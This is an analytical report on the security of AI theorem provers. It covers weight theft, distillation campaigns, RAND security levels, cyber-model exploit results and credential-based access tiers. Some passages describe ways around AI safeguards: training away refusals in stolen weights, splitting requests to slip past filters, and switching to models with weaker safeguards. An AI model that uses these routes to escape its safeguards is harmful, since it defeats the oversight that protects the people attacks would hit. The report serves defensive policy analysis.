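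Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, restored the ability with 100 examples. Every example showed the model searching Lean's mathematical library during a proof, but the effect spread to unrelated tools in a different format. Accuracy on the general test rose to 83.8 percent, close to the original 89.4. The prover also kept its proving skill, solving slightly fewer problems than before on one benchmark (82.0 percent instead of 84.0) and more on another (25.8 percent instead of 21.5).

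This was more a loss of habit than of knowledge, since the model still had all the information it needed to write a request. Teaching a model facts it never learned would be harder. But the case shows that a failed test is weak evidence that an ability is gone from the weights, since anyone who had tested Goedel-Prover-V2 before those 100 examples would have called it useless for work with tools.

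A thief may not even have to restore the abilities a stolen narrow prover lacks, because a free general model paired with it could supply them. Chung and colleagues paired models this way to make their examples, with Qwen searching and Goedel-Prover-V2 writing the final proof. Qwen's own proofs had passed Lean's check about 0.5 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the combination. Liang and colleagues had likewise used Gemini 2.5 Pro to propose intermediate steps and a small DeepSeek prover to prove them, which helped them solve five olympiad problems that no open prover was known to have solved.

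### The Firefox test

General models that are good at proofs come from the same families as models that are good at attacking software. The clearest measurement of attacking ability uses Firefox 147, a version of the web browser with known flaws that have since been repaired. It tests whether a model can turn a crash into a working attack.

According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model received 50 categories of crashes that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in the browser's JavaScript engine. It had five trials for each category, 250 in all. To succeed, it had to read a secret and copy it to another directory. JavaScript doesn't allow this, so the exploit had to make the engine run code of the attacker's choosing. The engine ran without some defences, including the browser's process sandbox, which confines the damage when a page takes control.

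*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview produced a working exploit in 181 of the 250 trials and got partial control in another 29. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit in 2.

Nearly all of the 181 successes used the same two bugs, which Mythos Preview picked out as the most promising even when it started from a different crash. It still did better than the older models in a second version of the test without those two bugs, and it exploited four bugs across both versions. Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

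Since the crashes were given and the sandbox was off, the score doesn't show how often the model could break into a browser on someone's computer. Other results suggest that it sometimes could. Carlini and colleagues report one exploit that chained four browser flaws and escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. They also report that colleagues with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one by morning. But in outside tests, an early version could not find a new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

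Carlini and colleagues say Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to write exploits, and they attribute the skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, a developer can't avoid the skill just by leaving exploit-writing out of the training tasks. Later models have kept it. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the successors of the model inside EasyProver, and Anthropic called them its strongest models so far at cybersecurity. Firefox 147 was still among the tests. These results show that skill at proofs and skill at exploits occur together, but they don't show that training on proofs causes the skill at exploits.

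### Filtering the data and unlearning

A developer can try to make a model narrow in knowledge by filtering, which means removing hazardous documents before training. How much proving ability this costs depends on the subject. A prover for software has no need of virology, so removing it should cost little. (A prover that reasons about a world model of disease would need it.)

Knowledge of software security is much harder to remove. To prove that the parser is safe, a prover has to know what a buffer is and why a write beyond its end matters. The Rust statements that Ganguly and colleagues generated are difficult largely because the proofs have to deal with numbers that overflow and positions that fall outside a list. One of the bugs Leanstral found was an overflow, in which the program added 1 to the largest number that fits in 64 bits. A prover needs to know about overflow both to find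 that bug and to prove that a program is free of it.

A filter could still remove exploitation techniques from the training data, such as ways of arranging memory so that an attacker can make use of a single stray byte. Most safety proofs don't need these techniques. We can't tell from the Firefox result whether such a filter would work, because not training a model to write exploits is different from removing everything about them from its training data.

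Filtering out knowledge should withstand further training better than suppressing a habit does, since the thief has to supply the missing knowledge again. But much of that knowledge is public, and the thief can give the model the relevant document. Chung and colleagues saw something similar with harmless material. Once Goedel-Prover-V2 could search the library again, it solved problems with theorems that it could not produce unaided. A model may also infer what the filter removed, as the network did in Campbell and colleagues' chemistry experiment.

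Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a finished model by training it further, for example to give wrong or empty answers on a subject. It takes less compute than training a new model on filtered data, but it may only hide the knowledge. To find out, testers can retrain the unlearned model on the forbidden subject, do the same with a similar model that was never trained on it, and compare how many examples each needs to reach the same skill. If the unlearned model needs 100 and the other needs 100,000, the knowledge was still there. There seems to be no published test of this kind on a theorem prover, nor one that measures how much unlearning reduces proving ability.

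### Small provers

A small prover is less worth stealing because a thief who trains it further will probably end up with something no better than the small models that anyone can download and train. This protection doesn't depend on hiding anything in the weights.

Small provers used to seem only modestly weaker than large ones. With 32 attempts per problem, the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 75.6 percent of miniF2F, a set of mostly school-level competition problems, and a version almost a hundred times larger solved 82.4 percent. Leanstral has 119 billion parameters but uses only 6 billion at a time. It solves PutnamBench problems for about $4 each, while Seed-Prover 1.5, with almost the same score, costs an estimated $300 or more per problem. On the hardest of Mistral AI's algebra benchmarks, though, Leanstral solved only 34 percent of the problems.

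Leanstral solved 44 PutnamBench problems when each attempt could use up to 50,000 tokens (pieces of text, mostly shorter than a word) and 587 when the limit was 4 million. It sustains long attempts by editing files, running commands, reading error messages and revising its plans, which Mistral trained it to do. A general coding agent uses the same skills, so if a developer left them out to make the prover narrower, it would probably fail to find many of the harder proofs.

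Small provers can do the routine part of verification. Klaus and colleagues found that the provers they used in early 2026 handled case distinctions and simple arithmetic in cryptographic code well, but people still had to find the loop invariants. A developer could keep a strong general model under tight security to find the invariants and give the routine steps to a small prover that runs anywhere. This split doesn't weaken the proofs, but anyone who steals the general model still gets all its capabilities.

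## Theft of the model and copying through its answers

Weight theft means copying a model's weights without permission. The thief gets the full model and can run it on any large enough computer. Insider theft is theft by, or with the help of, someone with legitimate access, such as an engineer at the company that trained the model. An insider can also hand over the training methods, which help the recipient build the next model. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. It yields only a partial imitation, but the distiller never needs the weights and can start with a customer account.

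Stealing a model can be much cheaper than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief could generate more than 15 trillion tokens for what the model cost to train.

Training methods are harder to protect than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that they are scattered across code, documents, experiments and people's heads, and that a person can pass some of them on in a brief conversation. For example, an engineer could explain in a sentence how the LongCat prover got around its training checks, and save someone else a failed training run.

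### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report lists 38 kinds of attack in nine categories. For the report, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and looked for real examples of each kind. Four categories cover ordinary computer break-ins: running unauthorised code, abusing login details, undermining access controls, and bypassing them, for example through a less secure copy of the weights. The other five are attacks specific to AI (including distillation), access to protected networks, physical intrusion, tampering with suppliers, and bribing or pressuring people.

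A prover could help protect a model's weights against some kinds of theft. Engineers could use it to prove that the software guarding the weights has no memory errors, and RAND includes formal verification of key hardware at its highest security level. But such a proof doesn't stop an employee from taking a bribe, and RAND stresses that strong protection against one category of attack doesn't make up for a gap in another.

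RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and defines a security level (SL) for each. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access controls |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Encrypted weights, kept only on servers |
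| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that let staff use the weights but make copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, who can mount over 100 a year | Limits on outgoing data, enforced by hardware |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first | A completely isolated network |

The three highest levels also require two, four and eight independent layers of security. Suppose an attacker has a one in four chance of getting past each layer. The attacker would then get past two layers one time in 16, four layers one time in 256, and eight layers one time in 65,536. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. An employee whose job involves the weights is already inside several of them, which is one reason experts told RAND that insiders are a significant source of risk.

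The experts mostly agreed about the lower levels but not about the top two. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some insisted on a few dozen at most. RAND concluded in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first revision of a standard for AI data centres at that level.

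### Twelve days for a terabyte

One advantage for the defender is that the weights are large. A model with a trillion parameters, each taking up one byte, fills a terabyte. At one megabyte a second, copying it takes

$$\frac{10^{12}\ \text{bytes}}{10^{6}\ \text{bytes per second}} = 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 11.6\ \text{days}.$$

Copying a terabyte of model weights would take a little over two hours on a gigabit connection, which moves 125 megabytes a second, but more than three years at 10 kilobytes a second. A developer can limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights, so that a theft takes long enough for someone to notice. If hardware enforces the limit, an attacker who controls the software still can't remove it.

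Whether such a limit is practical depends on how much data the model has to send out for its normal work, and a prover sends very little. The AlphaProof Code agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof in four weeks. At an assumed 50 bytes a line, that is 325 megabytes, or about 134 bytes a second on average. If the developer allowed ten times that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take about 24 years, even if every byte sent out were part of the weights. All 180 million lines of the OSS-Verify proofs would come to 9 gigabytes, less than 1 percent of the model.

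A popular chatbot has to send out much more data. If 100,000 people are using it and each receives 200 bytes of text a second, the service sends 20 megabytes a second, enough to move a terabyte in 14 hours. Limiting the outgoing data of each machine separately would help. A machine that serves 100 of those people needs to send only 20 kilobytes a second, so a thief who controlled that machine alone would need about 19 months to move a terabyte, though one who controlled all thousand machines would still need only 14 hours.

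RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and caused little disruption, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The difference between the prover and the chatbot may explain part of that disagreement. The limit also has to cover every way of taking data out, including portable disks, since a terabyte fits on one small enough for an employee's pocket. A thief who accepts a less precise copy also needs less time, because rounding each parameter to half a byte cuts the transfer from twelve days to six. At one byte per parameter and a megabyte a second, copying a model of Leanstral's size, 119 billion parameters, would take 33 hours.

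A prover can also run without the internet, because everything it needs (the statement to prove, the libraries and the kernel) can be on an isolated network. RAND notes that commercial models are hard to isolate because they usually have to be available online, and it thought that serving customers at SL5 would need more research. A prover that works through a queue of jobs avoids much of that problem, and few customers mind if a proof arrives a day late. Isolation still leaves some risk, since RAND counts digital access to isolated networks among its kinds of attack, and someone has to carry new jobs in and finished proofs out.

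The bigger difficulty is that the prover may not be a separate model. If a developer runs one copy of a general model on an isolated network for proofs and a thousand copies online for chat, a thief will go after the online copies. Isolation therefore helps most with a model that is used only for proofs, or with one that the developer hasn't released, such as the models that found the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026.

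### What developers have promised

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. At its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep what it calls ASL-3 protections, which include filters on dangerous requests, bug bounties and security controls. Its recommendation to the industry at this threshold includes precautions against "opportunistic" theft of the weights, the same word that RAND uses for the attackers at SL2.

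Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for models that reach its novel weapons threshold and for models that can automate the work of top research teams. But it doesn't promise to reach SL4 on its own. For the novel weapons threshold, it plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3 that cover more kinds of use. For automated research, it plans ambitious projects on security against the best-resourced attackers, and it announced in April that it had launched them.

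GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not put the required protections in place in time. The company now argues that if careful developers pause and others don't, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Some of its commitments also depend on its competitors doing the same.

This argument is weaker for theft than for other risks. A rival's poor security exposes the rival's own model, so if Anthropic has the strongest prover, Anthropic's security largely determines what the best-equipped thief can get, whatever other companies do. The argument still has some force if strong security slows a company so much that a less careful rival builds the strongest model.

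Google aims for a lower security level against misuse. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, reports that the company's April 2026 framework sets a standard called Security Level 2+, which is RAND's SL2 with added measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also lets the company accept less than the recommended level if its security matches or exceeds what protects other models with similar capabilities, or if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. The first exception could keep standards low, since two companies with equally poor security could each cite the other as justification.

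So neither company has unconditionally promised the level of security that RAND considers necessary against leading state hackers. The companies may do more than they promise, and they have good reason not to publish the details. But the speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, says that laboratories sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. RAND's SL2 rules this out, though the speaker expects the practice to decline.

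### Learning from the answers

Limits on outgoing data do little against distillation, because the answers are supposed to leave. The distiller sends the stronger model requests $x_1, \dots, x_N$, collects its answers $y_1, \dots, y_N$, and adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a second model to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the second model gives to answer $y_i$. The more likely it makes the stronger model's answers, the lower this number. Developers do the same thing legitimately to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

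Distillation is easier to document than weight theft because every request passes through the developer's servers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. The same month, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed OpenAI's access restrictions to harvest answers, according to Just Security. Lawfare reports that Google described an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini models.

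The numbers grew over the year. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, accuses seven Chinese companies and gives counts for five of them:

| Accused company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
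| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

If an average exchange contained 8,000 bytes of text, the exchanges Alibaba harvested would total about 1.2 terabytes, slightly more than the trillion-parameter model's weights. But the exchanges can only be used to train another model to give similar answers, whereas someone who stole the weights would have the model itself.

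Limits on individual accounts don't stop such a campaign. In an earlier letter to US lawmakers, Anthropic said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to Lawfare. That is an average of about 26 exchanges per account per day, which looks like one person's ordinary use during a working day. Developers therefore have to notice that thousands of accounts are behaving alike. Even this doesn't work if the distiller buys records of other people's conversations, as Anthropic says SenseTime did. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes such purchases as much harder to stop than direct attacks.

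### The evidence and the replies

Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. Some details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. In September Anthropic added that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept answers for training. The evidence is specific, but Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and its two reports don't include the logs that would let outsiders check the attribution.

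The US government supports the accusations. In September, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (2026). It names six companies and describes distillation as the core of their AI development. At least one detail can't be right. The agencies write that DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models on answers collected from a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after that period, and R1 was already available in early 2025. This mistake is a reason not to treat the advisory as carefully checked confirmation, though it doesn't refute the accusation.

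DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to the accusations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* in February. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Chinese newspaper Global Times covered the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said distillation is common throughout the industry. Anthropic agrees that it is common but objects to the fraud and the lack of permission. Tian's reply does not settle the main factual question of whether Alibaba's people ran those accounts.

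Martindale reports that China has since warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that on September 30 OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

### Distilling a prover

None of these accusations names a theorem prover as the target. The closest link to mathematics is in the joint advisory, which lists "math capabilities" among the things Moonshot distilled from American models. The agencies also write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. Fable 5 is the model inside EasyProver, so Moonshot may have copied some of the reasoning behind EasyProver's proofs, even if it never asked for a proof.

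Anthropic reports that Zhipu's researchers turned public lists of software vulnerabilities into hacking exercises and tried to collect Fable's solutions. Fable's cyber safeguards spoiled the results, so Zhipu switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because it judged their safeguards weaker. Fable's safeguards therefore didn't keep Zhipu from learning the same skills from other models.

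Sources disagree about how much a distiller gains. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that, according to a White House memo from April, foreign companies can't reproduce the full capabilities of American models this way. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports from the same memo that the copies appear to match the originals at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic's experiments suggest that the gain can be broad. The company found that distillation can help a model acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities even if the harvested exchanges contain little about those subjects, and that the original model's safeguards don't carry over. Anthropic gives no figures, so we can't tell how close such a copy comes to the original.

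Provers may be easier to distill than chatbots, because distillers, like honest customers, can run a proof checker on the answers. The joint advisory recommends that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. A distiller may not be able to tell which of a chatbot's essays contain hidden faults, but the checker's kernel will reject exactly the broken proofs from a prover. The developer could still send valid proofs that are needlessly long or clumsy, which would make poorer training data.

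Anthropic also has Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes the text less useful for training another model. A prover's developer can't do the same with proofs, because the customer needs every step for the checker. But a finished proof leaves out the planning and failed attempts, so a model trained on such proofs learns what they look like without getting examples of how the prover found them.

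A distiller may need no more than that. Training on harvested proofs could improve a weak model until a few of its attempts succeed, and reinforcement learning could then improve it further using only the checker's rewards. No experiment in these reports tests how many proofs the first step would take. Published proofs could serve the same purpose without any fraudulent accounts.

Restricting access helps against distillation. Anthropic observed no distillation attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which is open to the public. Attempts through an approved customer's account would be harder to notice, but a developer can monitor each customer much more closely when it has a few hundred than when it has millions.

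### After a theft

Developers can respond to distillation while it is happening by banning accounts, requiring proof of identity and changing what the model reveals. These measures don't work against stolen weights, which run on the thief's own machines. RAND expects that a thief could use them "without restrictions or monitoring" and would need only computing power and the model's architecture, which might be apparent from the weights.

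The thief can also train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, since refusing is a behavior it learned in training. Training on 100 examples restored Goedel-Prover-V2's ability to call tools, which shows that changing a model's behavior can take little training, although nobody has shown that removing a strong model's refusals takes as little. The thief can leave out any filters that run as separate programs around the model.

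The developer also cannot log how a thief uses stolen weights. Anthropic's evidence against the seven companies came largely from records of how they used Claude. If one of those companies had the weights, Anthropic would no longer see which programs it was searching for bugs or which ciphers it was trying to break. NTIA, a US government agency for communications policy, notes in its report on openly released models that running a model locally limits monitoring of misuse in the same way. The developer may not know about the theft either. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. Published cases are therefore a poor guide to how often anyone has stolen weights or tried to.

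A public leak is even harder to contain than a theft by one group, because once thousands of people have copies, deleting the original download doesn't remove them. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

A model's size still provides some protection after it is stolen. A terabyte of weights needs at least 13 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and a long search for attacks may need many times that number. NTIA notes that people who run large or heavily used models are more likely to rely on commercial data centres, which can matter for legal takedown demands. A criminal group that rents its chips could therefore lose access if the data centre finds out what it is running, but a state with its own data centres does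 not face this risk.

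## Who may use the model and what may be published

Attackers can benefit from a prover without stealing or imitating it. They can pay for access, download a prover whose developer has released the weights, or read what someone else published after using one. Developers can restrict all three routes, but every restriction also keeps something from defenders.

### Two requests about the same parser

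The owner of the faulty parser might ask a prover to prove that the parser never writes outside its buffer, while an intruder might ask it to find an input that makes the parser do so. Both paste in the same code, and a capable prover gives both the same answer, a message of length 64. After the repair, both learn that no such message exists. The intruder can also send the owner's request word for word.

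A filter that checks only the text can't tell an intruder from an owner who sends the same request, so if it blocks 98 percent of the intruders who send it, it also blocks 98 percent of the owners. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues that a developer who judges by content alone will therefore always refuse some honest users and help some attackers. Training the model to consider the user's purpose doesn't solve this, because the model has to infer the purpose from the request, and an attacker can make one up. An attacker can also split a suspicious question into several ordinary ones, as in the earlier example of finding the bad length by asking for safety proofs that each cover fewer lengths.

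### Matching credentials to answers

Wybitul proposes getting evidence about users from outside the conversation. The developer defines risk categories in advance, and a classifier assigns the model's answer to one of them. The system then checks whether the user has the credentials for that category.

The first version would have only two categories of request. General programming and everyday questions would need no credentials. For advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and cybersecurity beyond the most basic textbooks, an institution would have to confirm that the user works there. An unverified user who asked for such material would get a refusal that names the missing credential. In borderline cases the model would answer, but the system would keep a more detailed log for later review.

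Suppose 100,000 people ask about the parser and 100 of them are attackers. If 60 percent of the honest users have the credential but only 2 percent of the attackers do, the system serves 59,940 honest users and 2 attackers. A text filter that kept out 98 attackers would serve only 1,998 honest users. These numbers are invented, but they show the advantage of a credential that is harder to fake than a sentence. Requiring the credential would still turn away 39,960 honest users, probably including many volunteers who maintain open-source software.

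The proposal has a weakness with provers, because the risk category depends on what the prover finds. If a program is safe, the answer is a proof, which looks like general programming. If the program has a serious flaw, the answer describes an attack, and the system withholds it from unverified users, including owners who need it to repair their programs.

The refusal also reveals that the code has a flaw. An attacker who keeps narrowing the range of lengths can use the refusals to find the length that triggers it, even though the system never shows an attack. The developer could prevent this by requiring credentials for every request to verify code, whatever the answer, but that would exclude many of the people a prover is meant to help.

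Wybitul also suggests building the classifier into the model. The model would have a small extra module for each risk category, trained only on examples from that category. Whenever the model needed the module, a gate would open and trigger the credential check. Wybitul presents this as a theoretical idea that still needs testing in large models. It might work for virology, but the gate for a software security module would open for nearly every safety proof.

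Credentials show who users are but not what they will do with an answer. Wybitul accepts that the scheme has drawbacks for privacy and fairness. He leaves the choice of credentials to later work, but AI companies have since had to make that choice.

### From Glasswing to three tiers

In April 2026, Anthropic initially gave Claude Mythos Preview only to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the aim as using the model's abilities for defence before similar abilities spread. The company offered up to $100 million in free use.

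On October 6 Anthropic merged Glasswing with a separate programme for verified security professionals. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules for the three new tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Testing firms and in-house teams whose core work is offensive | Organisations authorised to test critical systems, such as power grids |
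| What it unlocks | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Tests of critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for review | Two days | Two weeks | None; the US government takes part |

Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations applying for the two higher tiers must state that they carry out background checks and control the devices their staff use. Every tier forbids extortion, physical damage and mass destruction of data. The programme loosens only the cyber safeguards, so verified testers have the same biology filters as everyone else. In that respect it closely resembles Wybitul's proposal.

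People outside the programme can still ask the general models to find vulnerabilities in source code they own. But ownership can't be used to tell users apart when the code is open source, because anyone can have a copy. The safeguards on these models also block most cyber work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

Anthropic tested the tiers with ten challenges that each require a multistage cyber operation, giving Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each. *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt when the user had no special access. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 attempts at some point, and 4 succeeded. If every attempt had an independent 8 percent chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have an 81 percent chance of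 succeeding at least once. But a few easy challenges may account for all four successes, and 18 or 19 blocked attempts in a row should attract attention.

The safeguards matter because the model alone is not very selective about which requests it helps with. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports a test of agents without the extra safeguards used in production. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with legitimate and dual-use security tasks, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

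Some of the credentials that support an application for Red Team Access may be getting easier to obtain. A testing firm can cite a recent credit for a vulnerability in the public CVE catalogue, which used to be good evidence of skill and of willingness to report flaws responsibly. Now that AI finds unknown flaws in large numbers, a front company could use another model to find one, report it and collect the credit. Anthropic says meeting the listed requirements doesn't guarantee approval, so its reviewers may look for more.

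Anthropic normally keeps the data of everyone in the programme so that it can look for misuse, but organisations already exempt from data retention for its Fable or Mythos models can stay exempt. The exemption is useful to a company that wants to verify secret code, but it leaves Anthropic with less evidence if an employee there misuses the model.

In May Anthropic changed its policy on how Glasswing partners could share their findings, after lawmakers and others argued that the restrictions could put smaller organisations at a disadvantage. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote in a letter that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" (Quartz, 2026). A flaw in a shared library affects everyone who uses it, but only about 50 organisations had access to the model.

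Glasswing had helped uncover more than 100,000 vulnerabilities by October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). If each takes an hour to check, as in the study of Python packages, checking them all would take more than 50 person-years, not counting the time to write patches. Experts quoted in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* regard repair as the bottleneck. Anthropic (2026) concedes that the project has not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

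### OpenAI's cyber models

In *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026), OpenAI initially opposed limiting such systems to "a very small number of approved partners". It argued that attackers will use whatever is available, that advanced abilities spread quickly, and that the best defence is to equip many trusted defenders first. It proposed using security firms to reach defenders such as small hospitals, water utilities and school districts, many of which can't operate such a model themselves.

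OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, gives users more access as trust and need increase. In May it had three levels, according to The Decoder: the public model with standard restrictions, the same model with looser filters for defensive work, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refuses the fewest requests. At first, only vetted defenders of critical infrastructure could use GPT-5.5-Cyber. Individuals and organisations can apply, but OpenAI limits approved organisations to internal security work, so they can't build the model into a product for customers. Individuals who use the most permissive models must turn on stronger account protection, IT Brief New Zealand reports. Without it, an attacker could get the same access by stealing a password.

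In August OpenAI added two tiers for defensive work, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. On November 5 it released GPT-6 Cyber, at first only to selected Daybreak Red customers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, or 55 percent. An earlier OpenAI model had managed 166 with the same tools. OpenAI rated the model's cyber abilities Critical under its own risk framework, one step above its predecessor's High rating.

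OpenAI therefore released its strongest cyber model in much the way it had criticised in April. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, attributes the small initial group to concern about misuse. OpenAI plans to extend access to all Daybreak Red customers. Anthropic moved from a short list towards broader access, so both companies now offer weaker or more restricted models to almost everyone and the most permissive ones to a few organisations.

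OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes another safeguard, training the model to stay within the scope a researcher sets. This could stop an agent from moving from a test machine to someone else's server. The training doesn't help if the researcher sets the scope dishonestly, since the model generally can't determine who owns the machine.

### Provers that anyone can download

These checks do not apply to models with open weights, which anyone can download and run without an account. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Goedel-Prover-V2, LongCat-Flash-Prover and Leanstral 1.5 all have open weights. Leanstral scores highest of the four on PutnamBench, but well below Claude Fable 5 in EasyProver.

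On PutnamBench, open provers are months behind closed ones. Leanstral, an open model, came within a percentage point of ByteDance's closed Seed-Prover 1.5 seven months later. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* cites a 2024 estimate that open-weight models in general trailed closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. PutnamBench contains only mathematics, so the lag for proofs about software could differ.

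Developers' public policies on misuse vary widely. The Centre for Future Generations found in 2025 that Mistral, which later released Leanstral, had published only a framework for moderating users' inputs, with no further testing of what its models can do. Such moderation works on Mistral's own service, but people who run the weights themselves can leave it out. OpenAI, by contrast, postponed its planned open-weight model over safety concerns. Developers don't have to follow each other's precautions. In 2025 Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 as potentially high-risk for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek openly released a model with better scores on general benchmarks.

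The case for releasing provers is stronger than for most models. A company can run a released prover on its own computers to verify secret code, and volunteers can use it without having their identity checked. Users don't need to trust the publisher, because they can check every proof themselves. Outside researchers can study the weights for problems the developer missed.

The main argument against release is that nobody can undo it. If someone discovers a year later that a little extra training turns a prover into an excellent exploit writer, the developer can't recall the copies. The Centre for Future Generations also warns that the lack of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, because the models keep improving. It proposes allowing more openness only as developers demonstrate more safety.

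The most useful test for a prover would compare it with what attackers already have. The developer could train both the prover and the best open general model on attacks for a while, as a misuser would. If the prover ends up no better at attacks, releasing it adds little danger. A small prover like Leanstral might well pass this test, since most of the violations it flagged in Rust code were not real bugs, but the model behind EasyProver would almost certainly fail.

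### Three ways to release a result

A developer that keeps its prover closed still has to convince other people of what it has proved. It can publish the whole proof, announce only that the checker accepted it, or publish a zero-knowledge certificate, a piece of data showing that a proof exists without revealing it.

| Release | Whom or what readers must trust | Cost | What rivals can train on |
|---|---|---|---|
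| Full proof | Their own checker | Storage and rechecking | Every step |
| Verdict alone | The developer, or an auditor who ran the checker | Almost nothing | The statement, if published |
| Zero-knowledge certificate | The encoded checker and some cryptography | Heavy computing for the developer, little for readers | The statement, if published |

Readers must also judge the specification in every case. If it is secret, they can't know what was proved, only that something was, even if the certificate is perfect.

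A full proof is the most useful thing a developer can publish, both for readers and for rivals. Programmers who change the software can adapt the old proof instead of asking the developer for a new one. Rivals can break the proof into small training examples, each showing what remained to be proved at some point and which step came next. The AlphaProof Code release is 2.6 times the size of Mathlib, so it can yield a great many of these examples. The developer could make the proof less instructive by publishing only the low-level version that the kernel reads, without the more readable script that generated it, but that would also make the proof harder for honest programmers to maintain.

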